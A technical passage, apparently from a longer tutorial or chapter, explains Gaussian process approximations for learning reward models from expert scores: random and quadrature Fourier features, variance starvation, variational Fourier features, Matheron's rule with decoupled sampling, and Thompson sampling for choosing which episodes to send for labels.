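Splitting the function variance into two parts, as *Sequential sparse Gaussian process quantile regression* (2026) does, helps us decide whether to add an inducing point or ask for a label. The residual variance falls when we add inducing points, and the part from uncertainty about $\mathbf{u}$ falls when we add data. In the example with the inducing point at $x=1$, the variance of 0.642 at the labels consists of 0.632 residual variance and only 0.010 from uncertainty about $u$, so the remedy is another inducing point rather than an eleventh label. The paper's method collects new data where uncertainty about $\mathbf{u}$ contributes most. This would be a poor guide for finding new behaviour, because that part is close to zero far from every inducing point. The total function variance is the better basis for queries,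 once the labelled episodes have inducing points of their own.

If training moves the inducing points, it is worth computing the residual variance of every labelled episode afterwards and comparing it with the noise variance divided by the number of similar labels. This needs no new scores and takes order $nm^2$ operations. Uhrenholt and colleagues' method needs the same check because it puts a prior on the number of inducing points and learns which ones to drop. Dropping a point with no labels near it is harmless, because the variance there returns to its prior value, but dropping one that covers labelled episodes can bring the error back.

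This check can't detect one risk in Jafrasteh and colleagues' method. A neural network produces a new set of inducing points for each input, together with the mean and covariance of $q(\mathbf{u})$. The method needs far fewer points per prediction, and it matched or outperformed standard methods on their benchmarks. For an unfamiliar episode, however, the network may place inducing points right next to the episode and output a small covariance $S$. Training adjusted the network only at labelled inputs, so the variance it produces for such an episode hasn't been checked against any label.

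## Random Fourier features and variance starvation

An inducing point mainly affects predictions near its location. Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, are waves that run across the whole input space. They greatly reduce the computation needed to score episodes as sums over their steps. But with these features, every label affects predictions everywhere, even for behaviour unlike anything the expert has scored.

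### From a kernel to a linear model

The method rests on Bochner's theorem, which implies that any continuous stationary kernel with variance 1 is an average of cosines:

$$k(x-x') = \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\left[\cos\left(\omega^\top(x-x')\right)\right]$$

Here $\omega$ is a vector with one frequency per input feature, and the kernel determines the distribution $p$. For the squared exponential, $p$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\ell$, so a short lengthscale means high frequencies. Replacing the expectation by a sample average gives an algorithm:

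1. Draw $D/2$ frequency vectors $\omega_j$ from $p$.
2. For each input $x$, compute $\sin(\omega_j^\top x)$ and $\cos(\omega_j^\top x)$ for every $j$ and multiply them by $\sqrt{2/D}$. The result is a vector $\phi(x)$ of $D$ features.
3. Model the reward as $f(x)=\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(x)$, where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ have independent standard normal priors.
4. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior over the weights.

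The inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is the average of $\cos(\omega_j^\top(x-x'))$ over the sampled frequencies, so it approximates the kernel. With $\Phi$ as the $n\times D$ matrix of the labelled episodes' features, the posterior mean of the weights and the function variance are

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi^\top\mathbf{y},\qquad v_{\text{RFF}}(x)=\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

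and the predicted score is $\hat{\mathbf{w}}^\top\phi(x)$. Setting this up takes order $nD^2+D^3$ operations, and each variance takes $D^2$. With fewer labels than features, it is cheaper to put the approximate kernel into the usual Gaussian process formulas. As Wilson and colleagues note, the matrix to factor is then $n\times n$ instead of $D\times D$.

For an episode, the sum of its steps' feature vectors replaces $\phi(x)$ and can be computed in one pass. The squared length of this sum approximates the episode's prior variance. With 2,000 features, trying each lengthscale on the 200 labelled episodes takes 200 million evaluations, 25 times fewer than the exact summed kernel needs.

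Random features also avoid the inconsistencies of DTC and FIC, because the linear model is a Gaussian process with the same kernel for labelled and unlabelled episodes. To get the variance of a policy's average reward, we average the feature vectors of its episodes and apply the variance formula once.

### The error in the kernel

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, derive the exact variance of the kernel approximation. For the squared exponential kernel and two inputs a distance $r$ apart, its standard deviation over random draws of the frequencies is

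$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left(1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

With 2,000 features, the typical error is zero for identical inputs, 0.014 at one lengthscale and 0.022 from two lengthscales onwards. The true kernel value at three lengthscales is only 0.011, so the typical error there is twice that. As the inputs move further apart, the true kernel falls to zero, but the approximation keeps oscillating with a typical size of about 0.022.

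A common variant draws $D$ frequencies instead of $D/2$ and replaces the sine–cosine pairs with single cosines, $\cos(\omega_j^\top x+b_j)$, with random phases $b_j$. Sutherland and Schneider prove that for the squared exponential kernel this variant has a larger error at every distance between inputs, though the difference shrinks to zero as the distance grows. With 2,000 features, its prior variance at a single input is off by about 1.6%, while the paired version's is exact. All three machine learning libraries they checked used random phases at the time.

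More features reduce the error slowly. In 1,000 trials on a range ten lengthscales wide, the largest error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt D$, so halving it took four times as many features.

They also bound how much the error can change a predicted score, but the bound is too loose to use here. With 200 labels and noise variance 0.1, it allows a change of four million times the largest kernel error, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores.

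### How labels reduce the variance everywhere

We can make a more informative, though rough, estimate from the kernel error. Take an unlabelled episode far from a labelled one. Their rewards should be uncorrelated, but with 2,000 features the model gives them a correlation of around plus or minus 0.022. The label then reduces the unlabelled episode's prior variance of 1 by the square of this correlation, about 0.0005. Two hundred nearly independent labels remove about a tenth of the variance. This estimate ignores noise, correlations between the labels, and kernel errors among the labelled episodes. It is also an average over draws of the frequencies, so a particular draw may do better or worse.

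Averaging over many distant inputs gives a more exact result. Over a wide enough range, sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ is $I/D$. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

$$\text{average function variance}=1-\frac{d}{D},\qquad d=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the approximate kernel matrix of the labelled episodes. The quantity $d$ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions that the data determine, given the kernel and the noise. Each term is below 1, so $d$ is always less than the number of labels. In the running example, with ten labels at $x=0$, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 10, so $d=0.99$, and 2,000 features lose only 0.0005 of the variance. For 200 unrelated labels, $d$ is about 180 and the loss is 0.09.

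The table gives the average function variance far from every label, which should be 1. We assume a noise variance of 0.1 and unrelated labels, and treat the labels' feature vectors as independent random directions.

| Features | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

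This is variance starvation. Unlike the subset of regressors, Fourier features start with the correct prior variance everywhere, but labels in one region can remove it elsewhere because the same $D$ weights determine the reward in every region. An exact process with a squared exponential kernel has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so no finite number of labels in one region can determine them all.

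Wilson and colleagues attribute variance starvation to the posterior not being stationary. Fourier features efficiently represent stationary processes such as the prior, which has the same variance everywhere, but the posterior's variance is small near the labels and large elsewhere. In the exact process, each label adds a correction that fades with distance. Fourier features are waves that don't fade, so they can fit the labels and keep the variance large elsewhere only if they cancel precisely, which takes many of them.

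Random features also distort the predicted scores. Far from the labels, the exact process predicts the average score, which is zero after centring. The random-feature prediction instead oscillates around zero, with a mean square of $\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|^2/D$. With 200 unrelated labels and 2,000 features, its standard deviation is about 0.3. Among a million unfamiliar episodes, the highest false score would be about 1.5 if the errors were independent. Anyone who picks the episodes with the highest predicted scores without discounting for variance would therefore tend to pick episodes whose high scores are errors.

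### Examples from the literature

Wilson and colleagues plot a posterior with 2,000 random features. It looks reasonable with four labels, but with 1,000 labels the predictions away from the data visibly deteriorate. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) shows a more extreme case, with 500 features and 5,000 labels that are close together and largely redundant. Away from the labels, the uncertainty is too small and the predicted curve is arbitrary.

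Redundant labels keep the effective dimension low but still do a lot of harm, probably because thousands of labels in one place make the average score there extremely precise. Even small errors in the kernel are then large compared with the remaining noise, so the model needs large weights to fit the data, and these make its predictions oscillate widely elsewhere. With fixed hyperparameters, the function variance does not depend on the scores, so it cannot be used to detect this.

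Wang and colleagues published another example of variance starvation in 2018. Mutný and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, reproduce it with 1,024 labels and find that random features give unreliable confidence bounds, though they call the example adversarial. In their own experiments, which search for a function's maximum, random features performed well from ordinary starting data but failed when the search began with more labels than features and all the labels were in one part of the range.

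### Whether a few hundred labels are few enough

As in that adversarial case, labels in reward learning cluster in one part of the input space when they come from a single early policy. But with 200 labels and 2,000 features, the average loss of variance is at most a tenth at any noise level, because the effective dimension cannot exceed the number of labels. A function variance of 0.9 instead of 1 has little effect on a ranking or a discount, and 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.069 at which Daniel and colleagues' rule queries the expert.

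Using fewer features can be dangerous even with 200 labels. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Li, Balakirsky and Mak, 2023) gives 100 to 1,000 as the typical number in applications. With 100 features, the variance after 200 unrelated labels is 0.08, barely above the query threshold. With 500 features and 2,000 unrelated labels, it is 0.03, which is too low for the rule to send new behaviour to the expert. A reasonable minimum for the squared exponential kernel is ten features per label.

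Episodes made of steps may need more features, because every step uses the same frequencies and the errors therefore do not average out over the steps. The correlation between two episodes' totals is off by the usual 0.022 if both episodes repeat a single step throughout, or if every step is unrelated to every other. If both drift steadily across ten lengthscales in the same direction, the high-frequency waves cancel within each episode and its total depends mostly on the low frequencies. We calculate an error of about 0.04 in that case, as if there were only 650 features. Two hundred labels on such episodes would remove about 30% of the variance.

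Treating each of 100,000 labelled steps as a separate label is even riskier. The effective dimension may stay in the tens if the steps are similar, but it can use up most of 2,000 features if they vary.

Two checks need no new scores from the expert. The first computes $d/D$, the average loss of variance, and the second computes $\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|^2/D$, the average squared prediction far from the labels. If $\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|^2/D$ is near or above 1, the false scores are as large as real scores typically are under the prior. Both quantities are averages over distant inputs for single feature vectors, so they can miss a local failure or the loss of variance for drifting episodes.

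Hensman, Durrande and Solin (2016) report in *Variational Fourier Features for Gaussian Processes* that training the frequencies along with the hyperparameters, to reduce the number of features, can overfit and doesn't converge to the exact process. Antorán Cabiscol advises against using random features for the posterior. He uses them only to draw functions from the prior, then conditions those functions on the data with the exact kernel.

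### Quadrature Fourier features

Random frequencies are an inefficient way to approximate an integral in one or two dimensions. Mutný and Krause instead use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard rule that fixes the frequencies in advance and gives each a weight. They scale the inputs so that each feature lies between 0 and 1, and write $\gamma$ for the lengthscale on that scale. With one input feature and $\bar m$ quadrature points, the largest kernel error is at most about

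$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\left(\frac{e}{4\gamma^2\bar m}\right)^{\bar m}$$

The bound starts to fall exponentially once $\bar m$ exceeds about $1/\gamma^2$. For a range five lengthscales wide, $\gamma=0.2$, so the threshold is about 25 points. With 25 points, the error is below 0.0001 and each input needs only 50 sines and cosines. A typical error that small would require about 100 million random features. On Wang and colleagues' example, the quadrature features reproduced the exact confidence bounds with a much smaller basis than the random features.

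The guarantee holds only inside the chosen range. Beyond it, the error can be far worse than with random features, because quadrature frequencies are almost evenly spaced and their cosines eventually come back into step. A three-point rule, for example, gives the approximate kernel

$$\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cos\left(\sqrt3\,r/\ell\right)$$

which returns to 1 at a distance of 3.6 lengthscales. With the ten labels at $x=0$, the function variance at $x=3.6$ would be 0.010 instead of 1, as if the expert had scored that behaviour ten times. By our calculation, a 25-point rule pushes this false match out to about ten lengthscales. The range must therefore cover every episode to be scored, as well as the labelled ones. This is easy to arrange for a fixed pool of a million episodes, but a policy that is still learning may leave the range later.

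Li and colleagues fitted 5,000 labels with a squared exponential kernel and compared several approximations with the exact process. Random features and Gauss–Hermite quadrature features both showed variance starvation, giving too little variance where data were sparse. The random features approximated the kernel poorly at short distances, while the quadrature features had large errors at long ones. This is compatible with Mutný and Krause's result, because the error falls exponentially only once there are enough quadrature points for the range and the lengthscale. With too few points, the rule's polynomial fits a rapidly oscillating function poorly.

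Li and colleagues' alternative rule fits cosines instead of polynomials. In their tests, it stayed accurate over a wider range of lengthscales with fewer features. It still replaces the kernel with a finite sum of cosines, so its accuracy also depends on covering the distances between all the episodes.

### Variational Fourier features

Random and quadrature features both replace the prior with a model that has finitely many weights. Hensman and colleagues instead keep the original prior and use Fourier features as inducing variables in the variational method. An ordinary inducing variable is the reward at one input, whereas each of these measures how strongly a particular sine or cosine is present in the reward function over a window $[a,b]$. The window is necessary because measuring this over the whole line would give a variable with infinite variance.

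The frequencies are whole multiples of $2\pi/(b-a)$, so each wave completes a whole number of cycles in the window. Let $\mathbf{u}$ now stand for these measurements. With a suitable definition of the measurement, the covariance between $\mathbf{u}$ and the reward at any $x$ inside the window is a vector of plain sines and cosines. This vector replaces $\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ in the SVGP variance formula, which otherwise stays the same.

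The formula still includes the residual variance, which random features lack. Inside the window, this residual accounts for high-frequency variation that the chosen waves cannot represent, and labels can't remove it. Outside the window, $\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ decays to zero and the function variance returns to its prior value. For the roughest Matérn kernel, of smoothness 1/2, the formulas imply that the variance is at least 86% of its prior value one lengthscale beyond the edge.

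Hensman and colleagues compared the method with random features on a small one-dimensional problem. They first fitted an exact process with the Matérn-1/2 kernel, then gave both approximations its hyperparameters:

| Frequencies | Random Fourier features | Variational Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Poor fit | Visibly better fit |
| 100 | Still unlike the exact process | Exact to numerical precision |
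| 500 | Still a poor approximation | Not shown |

The paper acknowledges that its choice of kernel exaggerates the difference. The frequency distribution of the Matérn-1/2 kernel has very heavy tails, which makes random sampling inefficient, and the problem is less severe for smoother kernels. The result is still useful evidence about the variance. The variational bound at 100 frequencies matched the exact marginal likelihood, so the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors was very small. By Burt and colleagues' theorem, a divergence that small means the variances are accurate at every input, including those without labels.

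In another experiment with a known marginal likelihood, a window narrower than the data gave a poor bound with every number of frequencies tested. A window much wider than the data produced false waves with 8 or 16 frequencies, but 32 frequencies removed them. The bound was low whenever the approximation was poor, so it can help in choosing both the window width and the number of frequencies.

For reward learning, the best window covers the labelled episodes with some margin. It doesn't need to cover the unlabelled pool, because the variance returns to the prior outside the window anyway. Stretching it that far may even do harm, because the waves span the whole window, and with too few frequencies, labels at one end can make the model overconfident at the other. The residual variance limits this overconfidence, but the part of the variance that the waves represent can still shrink.

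The method is also fast with many labels. Inside the window the sines and cosines don't depend on the hyperparameters, so we can compute their products in just one pass over the data. With $M$ features in one dimension, evaluating each new setting of the hyperparameters then takes order $M^3$ operations, however many labels there are. Hensman and colleagues fitted four million training points in a few minutes on a laptop. For total scores we can sum the features over an episode's steps, but we still need the exact kernel to compute the episode's prior variance.

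### More than a few behaviour features

Both deterministic methods combine the frequencies for each input into a grid, so the number of Fourier features they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Mutný and Krause's construction needs $(2\bar m)^q$ features for $q$ inputs. With $\bar m = 25$ points per input, that is 2,500 features for two inputs, 125,000 for three and about 300 million for five. For a target kernel error $\varepsilon$, Chowdhury and Gopalan report that random features need a number of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and quadrature features $(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^q$. With ten behaviour features as inputs, random frequencies are the only practical choice of the three unless the reward has a simpler structure.

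*Spectral Bounds for Kernel Quadrature* (2026) describes how to reduce the storage by keeping the grid as a product of one-dimensional pieces. This reduction does not extend to summed episodes, because a sum of such products over 500 steps is not usually a single product.

Variational Fourier features use a similar grid for kernels that multiply one factor per input. Twenty frequencies per input give about 1,600 features for two inputs and 64,000 for three. In *Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes*, Cheema and Rasmussen (2023) discard waves with a high frequency in every direction, which take up much of this grid but usually matter very little. They also average over small ranges of frequency, which extends the approach from products of low-order Matérn kernels to a broad class of stationary kernels, including the squared exponential.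 Their method relies on modest numerical approximations, for which they provide convergence guarantees, and is intended for problems with about two to four inputs.

Assuming that the reward is a sum of functions of one input each also avoids the grid. The number of features then grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so ten inputs with 50 features each need 500. Mutný and Krause, and Hensman and colleagues, describe this option. However, the additive assumption changes which behaviour counts as unfamiliar. Suppose the expert has scored ten slow, gentle episodes, ten fast, gentle ones and ten slow, rough ones. Under an additive model, the reward for a fast, rough episode is the reward for fast and gentle plus the reward for slow and rough, minus the reward for slow and gentle. With noise variance 0.1, its function variance is at most 0.03, although the expert has scored no fast, rough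 episodes. A squared exponential kernel on both inputs would give a variance close to 1 if slow and fast were three lengthscales apart, and gentle and rough were too.

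## Drawing reward functions for all unlabelled episodes at once

Random Fourier features make it quick to draw whole reward functions, but they represent the posterior badly once there are many labels. Inducing points represent it well, but drawing rewards for many episodes at once is still slow. Wilson and colleagues combine the two to draw a reward function from the posterior and evaluate it at any number of episodes.

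### Why the draws have to be joint

The function variance describes the error in one episode's score, but many decisions depend on the errors in several scores at once. In the ten-label example, episodes at $x=3$ and $x=3.1$ each have a function variance close to 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.995. The difference between their rewards therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If we treated the errors as independent, we would calculate 1.4 instead, and one of two nearly identical episodes could seem far better than the other. By contrast, drawing each step's reward independently makes the total for a repetitive episode look far too certain, as with FIC.

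Correlation also affects which episodes go to the expert. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 nearly identical episodes of an unfamiliar kind, and the learner sends the expert the episode with the highest drawn score. With independent draws, the highest of the 1,000 scores averages 3.2 prior standard deviations above the prior mean of zero. A joint draw gives all 1,000 episodes nearly the same score, which averages zero. Independent draws would therefore favour whichever unfamiliar behaviour is most common in the pool.

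Differences and totals have exact formulas, but the chance that a given episode is the best of a million does not. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, note that expectations involving many function values generally have to be estimated by averaging over simulations. The standard simulation method factors the full covariance matrix, which for a million episodes takes about $3\times10^{17}$ operations, or about a year at ten billion a second. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, points out that the procedure also has to start again whenever the inputs change, as they do when a policy trains on a drawn reward function and reaches new states.

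### Matheron's rule

The alternative is to draw from the prior first and correct the draw afterwards. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be jointly Gaussian vectors with mean zero, and suppose we observe that $\mathbf{b}$ equals $\boldsymbol\beta$. Wilson and colleagues derive the correction by splitting $\mathbf{a}$ into its best prediction from $\mathbf{b}$ and a remainder $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{b})^{-1}\,\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{c}$$

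The remainder is uncorrelated with $\mathbf{b}$, and for jointly Gaussian variables that makes it independent of $\mathbf{b}$. Observing $\mathbf{b}$ therefore leaves $\mathbf{c}$ alone and only replaces $\mathbf{b}$ with $\boldsymbol\beta$ in the first term. Writing $\mathbf{c}$ in terms of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ again gives Matheron's rule:

$$(\mathbf{a}\,|\,\mathbf{b}=\boldsymbol\beta) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \mathbf{a} + \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{b})^{-1}(\boldsymbol\beta-\mathbf{b})$$

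The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The rule is named after Georges Matheron, a founder of geostatistics, who never published it because he thought it too obvious. Astrophysicists rediscovered it in 1991.

For reward learning, $\mathbf{a}$ is the reward at any inputs we like and $\mathbf{b}$ is the vector of noisy scores. We draw a function $f$ from the prior, add drawn noise $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ to its values $\mathbf{f}$ at the labelled episodes, and compare the result with the expert's real scores:

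$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol\varepsilon)$$

In the ten-label example, suppose the average score is 1, the drawn function equals −0.5 at $x=0$, and the ten drawn errors average 0.1. The drawn scores then average −0.4, which is 1.4 below the actual average, so the correction at $x$ is $1.4\,e^{-x^2/2}/1.01$.

| $x$ | Prior draw | Correction | Posterior draw |
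|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The correction moves the function towards the scores at $x=0$ and leaves it almost unchanged at $x=3$. Correcting another draw from the prior would give a different function, which would also be close to the scores at $x=0$ but could vary at $x=3$. Lin confirms by direct calculation that these corrected draws have exactly the posterior mean and covariance.

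### The decoupled sampler

So far the rule saves nothing, because drawing the rewards of all the episodes from the exact prior also means factoring a matrix with a million rows. What Wilson and colleagues noticed is that it separates two difficulties. The cubic computation comes entirely from the prior draw, since the correction takes time proportional to the number of unlabelled episodes. The trouble with random Fourier features comes entirely from the correction, since they represent a stationary prior well. Their decoupled sampler therefore uses Fourier features for the prior draw and kernel functions for the correction:

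$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbf{w}^\top\phi(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \boldsymbol\alpha=(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\Phi\mathbf{w}-\boldsymbol\varepsilon)$$

The correction must use the exact kernel. *Feature Space Adaptation for Effortless Gaussian Process Flows* (2026) proves that if the prior draw and the correction both use finite features, Matheron's rule gives the exact posterior of the finite-feature model. That posterior suffers from variance starvation.

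To score a million episodes, each with a short feature vector:

1. Factor $K+\sigma^2I$ for the labelled episodes.
2. Draw $D/2$ frequencies and compute the labelled episodes' features $\Phi$.
3. Draw $D$ standard normal weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $n$ noise values $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. Solve for $\boldsymbol\alpha$.
5. Compute $\tilde f(x)$ for every unlabelled episode.
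6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each further reward function.

With 200 labels and 2,000 features, the first four steps take a few million operations. Step 5 takes about 4,400 operations per episode for each reward function, so evaluating 100 reward functions on a million episodes takes about 45 seconds at ten billion operations a second. Storing all the features would take 16 GB, but we can process the episodes in chunks because $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ determine the whole function.

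This version needs no inducing points, so it avoids the overconfidence that misplaced ones cause. When there are too many labels for an exact solution, we can draw the rewards $\mathbf{u}$ at the inducing points from an SVGP's $q(\mathbf{u})$. The correction then has one kernel function per inducing point, with weights $K_{uu}^{-1}(\mathbf{u}-\Phi_u\mathbf{w})$, where $\Phi_u$ contains the inducing points' features. Any error in $q(\mathbf{u})$ carries over to these draws.

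Inducing points are also useful when an episode's reward is a sum over 500 steps. The exact correction requires the summed kernel between every unlabelled episode and all 200 labelled ones, which takes 14 hours to compute. With 1,000 inducing points and 2,000 features, processing the whole pool takes about 25 minutes, and drawing each reward function after that takes under a second. The sampler also doesn't require each episode's own prior variance, which the variance formula does.

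The variance formula is better than draws for finding the variance of one episode, because an estimate from 100 draws has a typical error of 14%. Draws are more useful for questions about many episodes together.

Lin extends the exact correction to much larger sets of labels. Each draw requires solving one system of linear equations, however many episodes we then score, and an iterative solver can do this without factoring the matrix. One of Lin's solvers, stochastic gradient descent, often predicts well even when stopped before it converges. Lin finds that its predictive distributions are close to the exact ones both where data are plentiful and in regions far from any data. We should therefore check its accuracy at the edge of the labelled region, which new episodes reach first as the policy changes.

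### The error that remains

Far from every label, the kernel functions in the correction go to zero and only the prior draw $\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(x)$ is left. If the features come in sine–cosine pairs, the variance of this draw is exactly the prior variance for any number of features and labels. With 100 features and 200 unrelated labels, for example, the variance is 1, compared with 0.08 for pure random features.

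The correlations between unfamiliar episodes still contain the random features' kernel error, so Wilson and colleagues describe the error away from the data as constant. It doesn't grow with the number of labels, unlike the error when Fourier features also represent the correction. Closer to the labels, the approximate prior and the exact correction don't quite match. In the ten-label example, this mismatch changes the function variance at $x=1$ by about 0.017 from its correct value of 0.636.

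Drawing new frequencies for every reward function removes even this error from the covariance of the draws taken together. This works because the covariance for a fixed set of frequencies is a linear function of the approximate kernel, which equals the true kernel on average. However, the joint distribution of the draws is no longer exactly Gaussian. For short feature vectors, drawing new frequencies adds about two seconds per reward function.

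The formal bounds use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance between draws from two distributions over all ways of pairing them. Wilson and colleagues prove that the distance from the decoupled draws to the exact posterior is at most the error of the inducing-point posterior plus a constant times the error of the approximate prior. The constant depends on the locations of the inducing points but not on $q(\mathbf{u})$, so adding labels can't increase it if the inducing points stay fixed.

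They also bound the largest error in the covariance. The sampler's share falls as $1/\sqrt D$, so quadrupling the number of features halves it. But one factor in the bound is about a billion for 1,000 inducing points too far apart to be correlated, so the bound is too loose to show how large the error actually is.

### Tests of the draws

To measure the actual error, Wilson and colleagues drew data from Gaussian processes with known hyperparameters, placing the training inputs at random in a cube whose diagonal was ten lengthscales. They took 100,000 samples at 1,024 random test inputs and used them to estimate the 2-Wasserstein distance to the exact posterior. They ran 64 trials and gave both samplers the same total number of basis functions.

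As the number of labels grew, the pure random-feature draws got worse, especially in higher dimensions, where test inputs tend to lie further from the data. The decoupled draws stayed as accurate or improved. Their average is always the exact predicted score, and with more labels the draws stay closer to it. The test inputs came from the same cube as the training inputs, unlike episodes from a changed policy, for which the argument that the correction fades is better evidence.

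Another experiment used a Gaussian process to simulate a model neuron whose state at each step depended on the function value drawn at the previous one. The standard method conditions every new draw on all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. It took 10 hours, while decoupled sampling, which drew the whole function in advance, took 20 seconds with similar accuracy. Training a policy on a drawn reward function raises the same difficulty, because nobody knows beforehand which states the policy will visit. Lindner and colleagues, who train a candidate policy on each drawn reward function, could use decoupled sampling directly.

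### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to search for high-reward inputs. It repeatedly draws a function from the posterior, queries the input where that function is highest, and updates the model. To choose 20 episodes for the expert, we can draw 20 reward functions and send the best episode under each. Each draw selects an unfamiliar behaviour with about the probability the model assigns to it being best, regardless of how many copies are in the pool.

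Wilson and colleagues tested this on functions drawn from known Gaussian processes, and decoupled sampling matched or beat every alternative. One alternative drew independent values at a million random points, kept the most promising 2,048 and sampled those jointly. It did well in two dimensions but got worse fastest as the number of dimensions rose. Random features alone worked only when there were many more features than labels, and otherwise often did worse than simpler methods.

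*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains why approximate draws could still mislead a long search. With exact draws, the true reward at the best input and the drawn reward at the chosen input have the same distribution, so the difference between them averages to zero. Approximation can break this property, and the learner may then consistently underrate the best option.

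Vakili, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Thompson Sampling using Sparse Gaussian Process Models*, work out how much error a search can tolerate. They measure regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best input every time. Let $v$ be the exact function variance and $\tilde v$ the approximate one, and suppose that at every input

$$\frac{\sqrt{v(x)}}{a}-\epsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{\tilde v(x)} \;\le\; a\sqrt{v(x)}+\epsilon$$

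The predicted score must also stay within a fixed number of exact standard deviations of the exact prediction. The factor $a$ then only multiplies the regret bound by a constant, while $\epsilon$ adds a term that grows at least in proportion to the number of queries. In the decoupled sampler, $a$ comes from the inducing points and $\epsilon$ from using finitely many features in the prior draw. If the numbers of inducing points and prior features grow fast enough, the regret bound has the same order as for exact Thompson sampling. For Matérn kernels with many input features, the theory can again require as many inducing points as labels.

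The theory assumes draws with inflated variance and features built from the kernel's eigenfunctions, but the experiments use ordinary draws and random features. On two standard test functions with noisy measurements, Vakili and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 100 queries, using 1,000 random features and 250 or 500 inducing points. The best version found better solutions than standard methods that chose one query at a time and became too slow after about 750 queries. Cluster centres of the queried inputs made better inducing points than those chosen by Burt and colleagues' greedy rule, probably because the queries gather near the optimum, but this advantage is specific to searching for the best input.

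Their largest experiment resembles scoring a million episodes. The search looked for the top 10% of a library of 2.3 million molecules for use in solar cells, in 250 batches of 500. With 2,000 inducing points, it matched Thompson sampling with a Bayesian neural network, an established method for this task. Each draw covered only a random 100,000 molecules to save memory, but working in chunks would have made this restriction unnecessary.

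This success is not evidence that the variance returns to the prior, because the kernel depends only on the angle between two molecules' feature vectors. The features are all 0 or 1, so the prior correlation never falls below 0.5, even for molecules that share no features, and the correction never fades.

Thompson sampling can fail even with exact draws. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, construct a problem with two options where regret after $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$ with probability at least a constant times $T^{-17}$. For 100 rounds, $T^{-17}$ is $10^{-34}$, and they see little practical danger in this failure. Their analysis ignores the error of random-feature draws, which they suggest handling with more accurate features such as those of Mutný and Krause.

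*On the Sequentially Semiseparable Structure of SDE-Induced Kernels* (2026) draws prior values exactly, without random features, for kernels generated by stochastic differential equations. It uses a structured matrix factor for the draw and then applies Matheron's rule.

### Adding what the expert already believes

Experts often know something before they score any episodes, for instance that dropping the box is worse than any grip. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi, 2023) uses such beliefs to filter the prior draws. It keeps each drawn function with a probability that depends on how well the function agrees with the belief, then corrects the remaining functions to fit the data. The correction shrinks with distance from the labelled episodes, so the belief still influences the functions where there are no labels.

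Near the labels, though, the correction can make a function that satisfied the belief violate it. Hvarfner and colleagues write Bayes' rule as the belief multiplied by the ordinary posterior, which means filtering the functions after correcting them. With 200 labels, the correction takes so little computation that there is no reason to filter first.

A wrong belief also persists away from the labels. In their tests, optimisers performed about as well with misleading beliefs as with none, but an optimiser keeps collecting data in the regions its belief favours, and that data can correct the belief. A reward model that scores a fixed pool gets no such correction unless the expert labels some of those episodes.

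## Approximations with a proved bound on the variance

The decoupled sampler draws from whatever posterior we give it, so an overconfident $q(\mathbf{u})$ leads to overconfident draws. Burt and colleagues' theorem bounds the error in the variance at every input, but only if the divergence from the exact posterior is at most 0.1 nats, which we often can't verify. Two other methods guarantee a bound by construction. BKB (budgeted kernel bandit) keeps the function variance within a constant factor of the exact variance, with high probability. Computation-aware Gaussian processes produce a function variance that is never below the exact variance.

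### BKB

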